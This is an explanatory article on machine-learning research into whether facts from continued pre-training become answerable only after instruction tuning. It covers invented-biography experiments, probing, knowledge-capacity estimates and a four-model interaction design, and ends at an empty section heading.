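# Why facts learned in continued pre-training often surface only after instruction tuning, and how good the evidence is

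## What the two-stage picture claims and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and it picks up facts as a by-product. Developers can update a model by continuing this training on newer documents, but the model may still fail to answer questions about facts in those documents. For example, Wikipedia's article on the film *Oppenheimer* contains the words "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame". After enough passes over the article, a model will complete "Editing was handled by" with the right name, but it can still give a wrong name when a user asks who edited the film. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Wikipedia articles about films until it predicted them almost perfectly, but it answered only 27.6% of the questions about them correctly.

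The usual explanation is that pre-training on documents stores the facts, and instruction tuning, a later and much shorter round of training on questions and their answers, makes them accessible. On this two-stage picture, the film model has already stored the editor's name and lacks only the ability to produce it when asked. The picture is plausible, but it combines several claims that can be true or false independently, so evidence for one may not support the others.

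### How the training and the tests work

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training it goes through a document from the beginning and, at every position, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document $d$ of $|d|$ tokens, the quantity to minimise is the average surprise:

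$$L_d = -\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_t \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

Perplexity is $e^{L_d}$. At a perplexity of 10, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and at a perplexity of 1 it predicts every token with certainty. Pre-training trains the model to predict tokens in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Continued pre-training does the same with further documents afterward.

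A perplexity of 1 guarantees only that the model can predict the editor's name after the exact words that precede it in the article. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the sentence about editing does not mention *Oppenheimer*, so the model has to connect the name with a title that appeared much earlier. A question contains the title and the word "edited" but none of the surrounding text.

Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, uses the same arithmetic. The model receives a question $q$, and the procedure computes the loss on the tokens of the answer $a$ alone:

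$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Continued pre-training and instruction tuning change the same weights by the same rule, so nothing in how they work limits the first to storing facts and the second to making them accessible. That split is an empirical hypothesis. A network is called a base model before instruction tuning and an instruct model afterwards, including after any later stages such as reinforcement learning.

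Researchers test what a model's weights store by asking it questions with no document in the prompt. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) named this closed-book question answering, after exams that students take without their books. Answers are usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation.

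Exact match is a harsh standard. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that it had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Some of the others differed in wording ("katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" for "kate mulgrew"), some were correct answers missing from the key, and some were answers to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Jiang and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, with the relevant article in the prompt, and it still matched the reference on only 72.2% of the film questions. It therefore makes more sense to compare a closed-book score with a figure like that than with 100%.

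### Where the picture comes from

The idea of a language model as a store of facts took hold in 2019. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____", and had several models rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, without any fine-tuning. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, the best model, BERT-large, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time and in its top ten around 60% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22.0%, so the model's advantage was modest. Petroni and colleagues regarded their figures as a lower bound, since another wording of the same sentence sometimes worked better, and *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work in which more varied prompts raised the scores significantly.

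Roberts and colleagues used real questions instead of gaps. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion weights, on questions and answers with no supporting text, reasoning that the model would have to answer new questions from what it had learned in pre-training. The largest version of the original T5 reached 50.1% on the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Accuracy on validation questions typically levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 tuning steps, as one would expect if tuning taught the model how to answer rather than thousands of separate facts. But when they first continued pre-training for 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out, the score rose to 60.5%. So this earlier training mattered too, either because of its form or because the extra sentences added facts. The following year, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language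 Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) separated the model BART's difficulty in remembering details from its difficulty in answering questions after remembering them.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the general form of the picture in *LIMA* and called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here covers instruction tuning and the stages that follow it. They proposed that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use when it answers people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. To test this, they tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 hand-picked prompts and responses. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

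This was evidence about human preference, not factual recall, and the two can differ widely. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the *LIMA* examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. An AI judge preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's responses to maths questions 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned copy's 0.24% of the time. Yet the LIMA-tuned copy solved 14.7% of the problems, while the maths-tuned copy solved 46.5%.

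### Four claims and what would refute them

For a model that trains on new documents, the two-stage picture comes to this:

1. The documents put the facts into the weights. This is false if the trained model does no better at completing the original sentences, or at anything else that depends on them, than a model that never saw them. It is also false if the model had the facts already, which is why experimenters prefer recent events or invented people.
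2. The facts are in the weights before the model can answer questions about them. Two opposite results would count against this. The base model might answer as well as the tuned one as soon as the question takes a suitable form, and then the facts were never hidden. Or nothing short of training on the answer itself might ever produce it, and then there is little reason to think that the weights held more than a string of words.
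3. Instruction tuning adds access and no facts. A tuned model that answers questions about facts from the tuning pairs alone refutes the second half. A tuned model that does no better than its base model on facts from the documents refutes the first.
4. Instruction tuning has to come after the documents. The counterexample would be a model that meets the questions first, or mixed in with the documents, and afterwards answers new questions at least as well.

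Tuning can add facts, contrary to the claim that it adds none. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the training data of Llama-3 8B ends, and wrote a direct question about each. They tuned the base model on those questions, with the event and the answer as the target, and its accuracy rose from 8% to 65%. Because they tested the model on the same questions it had trained on, the result shows little more than that tuning can write a new fact into the weights. On questions that required one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023, accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. *Autolearn* (2026) reports something similar for facts on which a model had scored near zero. Training on question-answer pairs raised the score to 54% for a fact about graphene, but only to 6% for one about banana-shaped galaxies.

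The remaining claim is narrower and concerns held-out facts, which are facts in documents the model trained on, but about which it never trained on questions. If tuning on questions about some films improves the model's answers about other films, it cannot have learned those answers directly from the tuning pairs.

Even then, the improvement need not come from the documents. Before teaching either model about the news events, Raghavendra and colleagues compared the base model with one tuned on multi-step questions from an older dataset. The tuned model scored 32% on the direct questions and the base model 8%. Neither had seen the relevant documents, so the 24-point gain may have come from better guessing, a better grasp of the expected answer, or events that had leaked into the earlier data. An experiment that measures only the rise after tuning would count such gains as newly accessible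 knowledge, so it also needs a comparison model that gets the tuning without the documents.

Instruction tuning can also make stored facts harder to recall. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares a base model with its instruct version on questions about the area of places. The base model scored 0.29 higher when the instruct model answered through its chat interface, and 0.30 higher when both completed the same sentence, so the chat format does not explain the gap. The result covers one type of fact and shows only that instruct models sometimes do worse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning always makes what pre-training stored more accessible.

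*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answer pairs helped with held-out facts when included in pre-training but not when used in instruction tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that a skill missing at the end of pre-training is hard to teach in a short later stage, and that a stage long enough to teach it is in effect continued pre-training. If retrieving a stored fact in response to a question is such a skill, instruction tuning may come too late for a model that has never practised it.

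### A wrong format and a missing fact

A base model has learned to continue text, and an answer is only one of the ways a question can continue. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a base model may follow with a request for a cake recipe. Output like that scores zero whether or not the weights hold the answer. If tuning then raises the score, some or perhaps all of the rise may come from the model learning to answer at all.

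The simplest control is a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved questions about other facts before the test question. The model can copy the format from these examples, but they cannot add stored facts because they don't change its weights. Jiang and colleagues instead mixed 64 question-answer pairs into the document training, because their models lost the question-answer format after several passes over raw documents. This removes much of the format problem, but it means their "documents only" model had seen some questions.

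Another control, which needs no generated text, compares the probability the model gives the correct answer with the probability it gives a wrong one. Hewitt and colleagues did this with whole responses, checking how often a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama-2 7B did so in 80.4% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 77.4%. For OLMo, an open model whose makers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pre-training, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models could already match responses to instructions, but they gave every proper response too low a probability to generate it.

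This comparison is too easy to be a good test of factual access. Telling a recipe from a travel plan is much easier than telling Jennifer Lame from another film editor. In the experiment by Petroni and colleagues, BERT's wrong answers were generally of the right type. For example, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Conti. A test of factual access therefore needs wrong answers of the same type as the right one.

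Tests can also overestimate what a model knows. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) warns that prompts optimised on a set of facts can pick up the distribution of answers in the test. Such a prompt raises the score by steering the model towards common answers, without helping it recall any facts. Instruction tuning on thousands of similar questions could have the same effect. Holding out facts does not fully prevent this, because the held-out answers usually follow the same distribution. Comparing the result with the score for always guessing the most common answer, as Petroni and colleagues did, gives some protection.

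If a model answers in the right form and gives the right kind of name, but the name is wrong, trouble with the format is no longer a good explanation for the error. The model either stores the fact but cannot retrieve it, or does not store it, and asking more questions of the same sort will not distinguish between the two.

### How superficial is instruction tuning?

Several groups have tested how little tuning is enough to make a base model answer requests. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on the 1,030 responses of the *LIMA* dataset with the instructions deleted. An AI judge preferred the result to a normally tuned Llama-2 7B in 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untouched base model won 2.4%. Training only on poems raised the figure to about 23%, and applying three handwritten rules to the base model raised it to 24.4%. The rules, which contain no facts,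 gradually raise the probability of stopping, penalise repetition and shift the probabilities of 15 words.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found much the same with newer models and human judges. On standard benchmarks, their results for knowledge were mixed. The untuned Llama-3.1 8B scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad exam, and the instruction-tuned version scored 59.8%. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the tuned model did better, with 37.4% against 33.6%. The results of training on responses alone are good evidence that the habit of answering takes little training to add, but they do not show that a model with that habit can recall every fact it has stored.

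Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final matrix turns the result into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze the layers of a Llama-2 base model and trained only an addition to the final matrix, so that the output would imitate that of the model's chat version. They define anything this addition recovers as superficial, because it changes which words the model chooses but not how the model relates them.

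The patched models were as safe and as free of toxic output as the chat models. On average, the patch recovered 58% of the gain from alignment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 78% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. Chen and colleagues call these two tasks knowledge-intensive and conclude that alignment is more than superficial. The evidence is thin for stored facts, because GSM8K tests reasoning and arithmetic, and the smaller patched model nearly matched its chat model on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.66 against 0.68. Only the larger patched model fell well short, scoring 0.55 against 0.71.

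Raghavendra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by classifying errors by type. On maths and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 tuning examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added. But better performance with more examples does not by itself show that the ability is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the important distinction is between making accessible behaviour more likely and widening the range of behaviour a model can reach, and that supervised tuning can do either, depending on its examples.

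The most exact version of the hypothesis measures this in bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

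The program includes whatever it needs to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights. Under the hypothesis, many useful tasks need only a short program when it can use the model, but would need a long one without it. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so every measured length is an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pre-trained Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The three pre-trained models in the study had started between 2.6% and 29.6%.

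This definition also makes "access" measurable. The pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed a program of roughly 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Pre-training had made the performance reachable, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, though, that the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the effect. They also use program length to answer their critics. They argue that the hypothesis is compatible with performance continuing to improve beyond a few examples, since very high scores may need more information. They also point out that the patch to the final matrix yields neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what such a patch can achieve.

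Their main experiments covered maths, translation and instruction following, not factual recall, but the method would suit facts well. If a question has a thousand equally likely answers, recording the right one takes about 10 bits, so a program of 4,358 bits can hold fewer than 440 such answers. If a program of that size enabled a model to answer several thousand such questions about invented people, most of the answers must have come from the weights.

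## Experiments with invented biographies: facts memorised but not extractable

A model trained on web text may correctly state where Abraham Lincoln was born because it learned the fact from a biography, or because the question itself appeared in its training data. Nobody can rule out the second explanation for real people, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small language models from scratch on their biographies. The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly, but even after instruction tuning they could not answer questions about most of the facts.

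### The people, the biographies and the questions

Each person has a unique full name and six attributes. A program draws five of the attributes at random and independently, so a person's university gives no hint of the employer. The sixth, the city of work, is wherever the employer has its headquarters. For each attribute, the program fills in one of about 50 sentence templates. In the basic dataset, every person has exactly one biography, and the six sentences always come in the same order. This is the biography of Anya Briar Forger, with the question that belongs to each sentence:

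| Attribute | Sentence in the biography | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger? | 67,200 |
| Birth city | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger? | 200 |
| University | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | Which university did Anya Briar Forger study? | 300 |
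| Major | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | What major did Anya Briar Forger study? | 100 |
| Employer | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for? | 263 |
| City of work | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | Where did Anya Briar Forger work? | depends on employer |

The main model was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers and 124 million weights. It trained on the biographies for 80,000 steps, or more than 500 passes over each one. Allen-Zhu and Li then tuned it on all six questions for half of the people and tested it on the questions for the other half. The biographies of both halves had appeared equally often in the earlier training. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

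The test uses held-out facts. The tuning set contained 300,000 solved questions in the same six forms as the test questions, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain a wrong answer.

### What the model could recite and what it could answer

After the first phase, the model predicted the tokens that state the six attributes with well over 99% accuracy. After tuning, it correctly answered almost every question about the people in the tuning set, but its mean accuracy on the held-out people was 9.7%.

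Low-rank tuning generally worked only slightly better than full tuning, and the 9.7% is a low-rank score. Full tuning changes every weight, so it might have failed because it damaged what the model had stored. Low-rank tuning does much less damage because it leaves the original weights frozen and learns only a small correction to some of them. Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the learning rate and the size of the correction, without success. A model with 682 million weights, nearly 7,000 for every person, also failed after about 1,350 passes over each biography.

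The paper's abstract gives the accuracy for facts like these as 0% rather than 9.7%. The 0% is a fair rounding for employers but wrong for birth dates, on which the model scored 33%. Part 3.2 of the series reprints the scores for the other attributes, given here with the score from always choosing the most common answer in brackets. The model got 2.3% of the universities right (0.3%), 4.0% of the majors (1.0%), 1.1% of the employers (0.4%) and 13.8% of the cities of work (13.7%). The bracketed score for cities of work is high because 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York. Birth dates and cities of work together contribute about 7.8 points of the 9.7% average.

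The birth date is the only attribute that comes directly after the name, so the model has only the name to predict it from. By the time the model predicts the employer, it has also read the birth date, birth city, university and major. Birth date and birth city have more than 13 million possible combinations, so those two alone almost always identify one person among 100,000. Training rewards a correct prediction whatever clue the model uses, and "born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton" works as well as the name. A question supplies the name but none of the other clues. The sentence about the editor of *Oppenheimer* poses the same difficulty.

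### Which changes to the text help

If this explanation is right, varying the text of the biographies without changing the facts should make the facts extractable. Allen-Zhu and Li trained new models on biographies varied in several ways, then tuned and tested the models as before. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out people.

| Biographies of each person | All six attributes | University | Employer | City of work |
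|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| One, in a random order | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41 | 30.9 | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| One wording in five random orders | 70 | 58.3 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 | 91.3 | 95.1 | 98.7 |

Rewording alone raises the mean to 41%, but it does little for the employer and nothing for the city of work. These facts come last in all five versions, so the model can still predict them from the text before them. Reordering alone brings both facts above 90%. Combining rewording and reordering works best.

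Reordering helps only if the same person's facts appear in more than one order. When each person has a single biography with its facts in random order, the mean falls to 4.4%. In these biographies, the birth date no longer consistently follows the name.

With five random orders, the employer comes first in at least one biography for about 60% of people. For the other 40% it never directly follows the name, yet the model gives the right employer for 95.1% of held-out people, so a fact evidently does not have to directly follow the name. It seems to be enough that the other clues change between versions while the name stays the same.

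Accuracy also rose when every sentence of the single biography used the full name instead of "she", with the wording and order otherwise unchanged. It went from 1.1% to 50.5% for employers and from 2.3% to 63.0% for universities, but stayed at 14.1% for the city of work. The employer still came just before the city and determines it, so the model could predict the city from the employer without connecting it with the person.

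The failure also occurs with biographies that don't follow templates. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama write a more natural biography of each person, with invented details and the facts in varying order. With one such biography per person, a larger model of 302 million weights answered 10.0% of held-out questions correctly.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), by another group, used the recipe of five reworded and reshuffled biographies. The model again answered questions about single facts almost perfectly. It stayed at chance on questions that required combining two or three facts, even though it had memorised each fact and could state it on request. "Extractable" in these experiments therefore means that a model can answer a direct question about one fact, which does not show that it can combine that fact with others.

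### Where in the biography a fact becomes readable

To see what the variation changes inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li used position probing. They gave the model a biography up to the point just before one of the attributes, for example after "She had a professional role at". They then took the 768 numbers in the network's last layer, from which the model would normally predict the next token, and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict one of the person's attributes from them. The network stayed frozen except for a very small correction to its input layer, which adapted it to the new task.

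Six stopping points and six attributes give 36 combinations. Just before an attribute, the probe should succeed, because the model is about to produce the answer. The earlier stopping points are the informative ones. If the probe can predict the employer at the start, when the model has processed little more than the name, the model has connected the employer with the person. If the probe succeeds only near the end, the model depends on the intervening facts to produce the employer.

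For the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe identified the first token of the employer's name about 2% of the time from the earlier positions and 99.5% of the time from the position just before the name. For the model trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, it reached 99.9% from the first position. The two models could recite their biographies about equally well, but only in the second could the probe reliably identify the employer from the person's name alone.

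In another dataset, only the order within pairs of facts was fixed. The university always came before the major, the birth date before the birth city, and the employer before the city of work, but the order of the three pairs varied. The probe predicted the second fact in a pair much better once the model had read the first. This is good evidence that the model attaches a fact to whatever regularly precedes it.

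A second kind of probe gives the model only the person's name. Across datasets, its accuracy closely followed accuracy on held-out questions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because probing and question tuning both involve training lightly on some people and testing on others, and so would be expected to succeed and fail together. Position probing adds more because it shows where in the text a fact becomes readable.

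A failed probe means that a simple classifier cannot read the fact from the model's activity at that point. The fact is still in the weights, since the model can complete the sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li also let the probe make small changes to the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, but this did not help significantly.

The problem also appears in models that don't read strictly left to right. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model on the biographies. Such models fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so sentence order matters less to them. The model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, even with varied text. A likely reason is that it fills a blank from the most closely related word nearby. If "Bellevue" is blank, the state abbreviation "WA" next to it is a better clue than the person's name. Month, day and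 year give no such hints about one another, and many majors are single words.

### Memory was not full

A model that had run out of room might also store facts badly. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides a way to check, because it measures how many bits of factual knowledge a model has stored per weight. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ weights, the measure is

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

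Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible sets of attributes. The quantities $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average loss on a whole name and on a whole set of attributes. If the model predicts every attribute with certainty, $p_2$ is 0 and each person's attributes add $\log_2 S_0$, or about 47.6 bits. If it does no better than chance, $p_2/\ln 2$ equals $\log_2 S_0$ and the attributes add nothing.

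Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights on invented biographies of up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit. The depth and width of the network made little difference.

By this measure, the information about the 100,000 people in the original experiment, including their names, comes to about 5.8 million bits, which would fill about 3 million weights. The model had 124 million weights, so a lack of space cannot explain why it failed.

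The 2-bit law is based on how well a model predicts its training text, and 99% memorisation had already occurred alongside only 9.7% extraction. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore checked whether the law also holds for facts that a model can give when questioned. They tuned their models on questions about half of the people and counted correct answers about the rest. The law largely held, and total accuracy was lower only in models right at the limit of their capacity, by a factor of 1.2.

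The biographies in that test had a new wording and order almost every time they appeared. When each person had a single, unchanging biography, the models still stored close to 2 bits per weight, but almost none of that information was extractable. A developer who looked only at how well a model predicts its documents would not notice this problem.

The exact constant depends on what one measures. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight for random sequences, which contain no facts to ask about. Estimates for real knowledge are further apart. Part 3.3 estimates that a model with 7 billion weights could store the contents of English Wikipedia and textbooks. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment which estimated, after only 50 to 200 passes over the data, that Wikidata alone would need around 1,000 billion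 weights. On either estimate, a model with 124 million weights had ample room for these biographies.

### Questions mixed in with the biographies

A model can learn extractable facts from a single fixed biography per person if questions are mixed into its training. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model from scratch on everyone's biographies together with questions about half of the people. It answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% for a model trained on the same biographies first and the questions afterwards. With biographies written by Llama, mixed training reached 77.7%. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that instruction tuning has to come after the documents, at least for small models trained from scratch.

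Questions supplied 80% of the training tokens in the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the model's performance on biographies and questions as it trained, separately for people with and without questions in the data. The model first learned the facts about the people with questions from the questions themselves. It then connected those facts with the same people's biographies, and this carried over to the people who had only a biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test, starting with the exam answers and opening the textbook afterwards.

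The model did well even on people about whom it had never seen a question, so it could not simply have memorised the answers to those questions. One possible explanation is that answering a question requires the model to recall an attribute from the name alone. Once it can do that for half of the people, it can also use the name to predict their biographies, and it can learn everyone else's in the same way. Consistent with this, a larger share of questions in the training data improved the results on held-out people, especially when the biographies varied little.

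Storing facts in two formats may be a disadvantage when a model has little spare capacity. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes models trained on biographies and question-answer pairs about the same invented people, with enough people to fill the model. Storing one format left less capacity for the other. The models came close to 100% on the pairs, apparently because the less ambiguous format took up more of the capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed model had capacity to spare, so it did not have this problem.

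### Help from people with more biographies

Real text contains many accounts of a famous person's life and perhaps one of an obscure person's. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding another 100,000 invented people, whom they call celebrities, with five reworded and reshuffled biographies each. The original people kept one biography each, in a random order. The researchers then tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities.

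Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies were unchanged and the tuning did not include these people. With the biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes could also detect the original people's attributes earlier in the text than before. So how a model stores one person's facts depends on the other documents it trains on, and a fact that appears in only one document can still be extractable.

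The celebrities' biographies raised accuracy less when their sentences came in varying orders and the other people's came in a fixed order. Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced these biographies with a large collection of Wikipedia articles and books, which made up half of the training sequences. The model's English improved, but it still had trouble answering questions about the invented people.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation of the celebrity effect. They trained models on similar biographies and found that a model first learns which answers are common, then stalls before it begins to learn facts about individuals. During the stall, it learns to look back at the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this was the bottleneck, they trained a new model but replaced its attention patterns, which determine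 which earlier words it uses, with those of a model past this stage, and the stall disappeared.

The stall is also shorter when some people appear more often than others. A model could learn from celebrities' biographies which parts of a text to attend to, then apply this to everyone else. This explains faster learning better than it explains why already memorised facts become extractable. Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, and they suggest that the effect may be larger in the original experiment, where the model trained repeatedly on a single biography of each less famous person.

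### How far the result carries

The design is a strong test of cause because the facts are random, so the model cannot guess them from general knowledge, and the people are invented, so they cannot have appeared in earlier training. The first and last rows of the table of text variations use the same people, facts and kind of tuning. Only the text differs, and accuracy rises from 9.7% to 96.6%. In these models, the way the documents present the facts limits extraction. Later tuning on the questions does not remove that limit, which is enough to refute the two-stage picture as a general law.

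Allen-Zhu and Li tried many settings of two tuning methods on one kind of question. Their negative result is strong evidence about that procedure and suggestive evidence about others, but it does not rule out that other later training could make such facts extractable.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on how often this happens in a model already trained on web text. Such text contains many differently worded accounts of the same people, along with many questions and answers. If a pre-trained model has learned from them to connect facts with names, as the celebrity result suggests it might, a single new document could be enough to make a fact extractable. But training on Wikipedia articles and books did not have this effect in the small model. The 100,000 biographies, with their facts in identical order, are also far more uniform than any collection of documents a developer is likely to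 use, which may make the failure look more common than it is.

Adding facts to a finished model also differs from learning them at the start. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training one of their models on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within the first few hundred steps, while learning little about the new ones. Other text can also interfere with storage. In Part 3.3, mixing seven parts useless text with one part biographies cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when those facts appeared 100 times. Starting the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. In such cases, a wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact properly, so better access would not help.

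The benefit of rewording also depends on how the model is trained. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* contrasts two earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li saw gains with 96 sequences per training step, but a 2024 study that used 2,048 longer sequences per step found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. In the paper's own experiments, paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with 1 billion weights and helped only models with at least 7 billion.

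*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for research on memorisation, comes closer to normal conditions because its models learned the biographies alongside ordinary pre-training text. When the prompt contained everything about a person except one fact, models trained on the original biographies supplied that fact more reliably than models trained on paraphrases. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better if it had trained on paraphrases. One would expect this if varying the text ties facts to the person rather than to the surrounding words, as repeating one text does.

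## Comparing models with and without each training phase

Real documents, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, may contain facts that a model has already learned. Instruction tuning alone can also improve the model's guesses, as it may have done in the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues. Separating these effects from newly accessible knowledge requires four versions of the same base model: one with only continued pre-training, one with only instruction tuning, one with both and one with neither.

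### The interaction effect

Suppose all four models take the same closed-book test on the new documents and get these scores, which are invented:

| | No instruction tuning | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No new documents | 10% | 20% |
| New documents | 12% | 45% |

Without tuning, the documents add 2 points. With tuning, they add 25. The interaction effect is the difference between these two gains:

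$$I = (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{tuning only}}) - (A_{\text{documents only}} - A_{\text{neither}}) = (45 - 20) - (12 - 10) = 23$$

The two-stage picture predicts a large positive value. If the base model can already use what it learned from the documents, the value should be near zero. An experimenter with only the bottom row would see a 33-point rise and might attribute all of it to newly accessible facts, although tuning adds 10 points even to a model that was never trained on the documents.

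A positive value can also come from a test that the base model fails for reasons unrelated to the facts. Say a model can recall the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, and gives its answers in a form that the scoring accepts a share $f$ of the time, so that its score is $fk$. The documents raise $k$ from $k_0$ to $k_1$. Tuning raises $f$ from $f_0$ to $f_1$ and does nothing for recall. The interaction effect is then

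$$I = (f_1 - f_0)(k_1 - k_0)$$

which is positive although tuning gave access to nothing. If the documents raise recall from 20% to 45%, and the base model gives a usable answer one time in five while the tuned model always does, the four scores are 4, 9, 20 and 45. The interaction effect is 20 points, nearly as large as in the first example.

A model that cannot yet connect an answer with its letter scores about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, even if it knows the answers. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that a model's scores on the lettered version of MMLU began to rise only after about a trillion tokens of pre-training. The cloze form leaves out the letters and ranks the answers by the probability the model gives to each one's text. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) recommends the cloze form for weaker base models and the lettered form for stronger ones. It lists published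 scores for the same base model, Llama-3 8B, on a set of school science questions. The model scored 60.2% in the cloze form and 78.6% with letters, with 25 solved examples in the prompt both times. Some of the difference may arise because the lettered form shows the model all the options together, which helps it rule out the wrong ones.

One remedy is to train every model on the test's type of task beforehand, so that none has an advantage from having seen more such tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes this method and its main weakness, which is that the results depend heavily on the training examples. The method doesn't suit the four-model design because it would tune the two models that are supposed to stay untuned. Few-shot prompts are the nearest substitute.

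The interaction effect also depends on the starting scores. Suppose training on the documents raises the score from 5 to 10 without instruction tuning and from 20 to 40 with it. The score doubles in both cases, but the gains are 5 and 20 points, so the interaction effect is 15 points. An interaction effect is therefore hard to interpret without all four scores.

### Six models and a year of news

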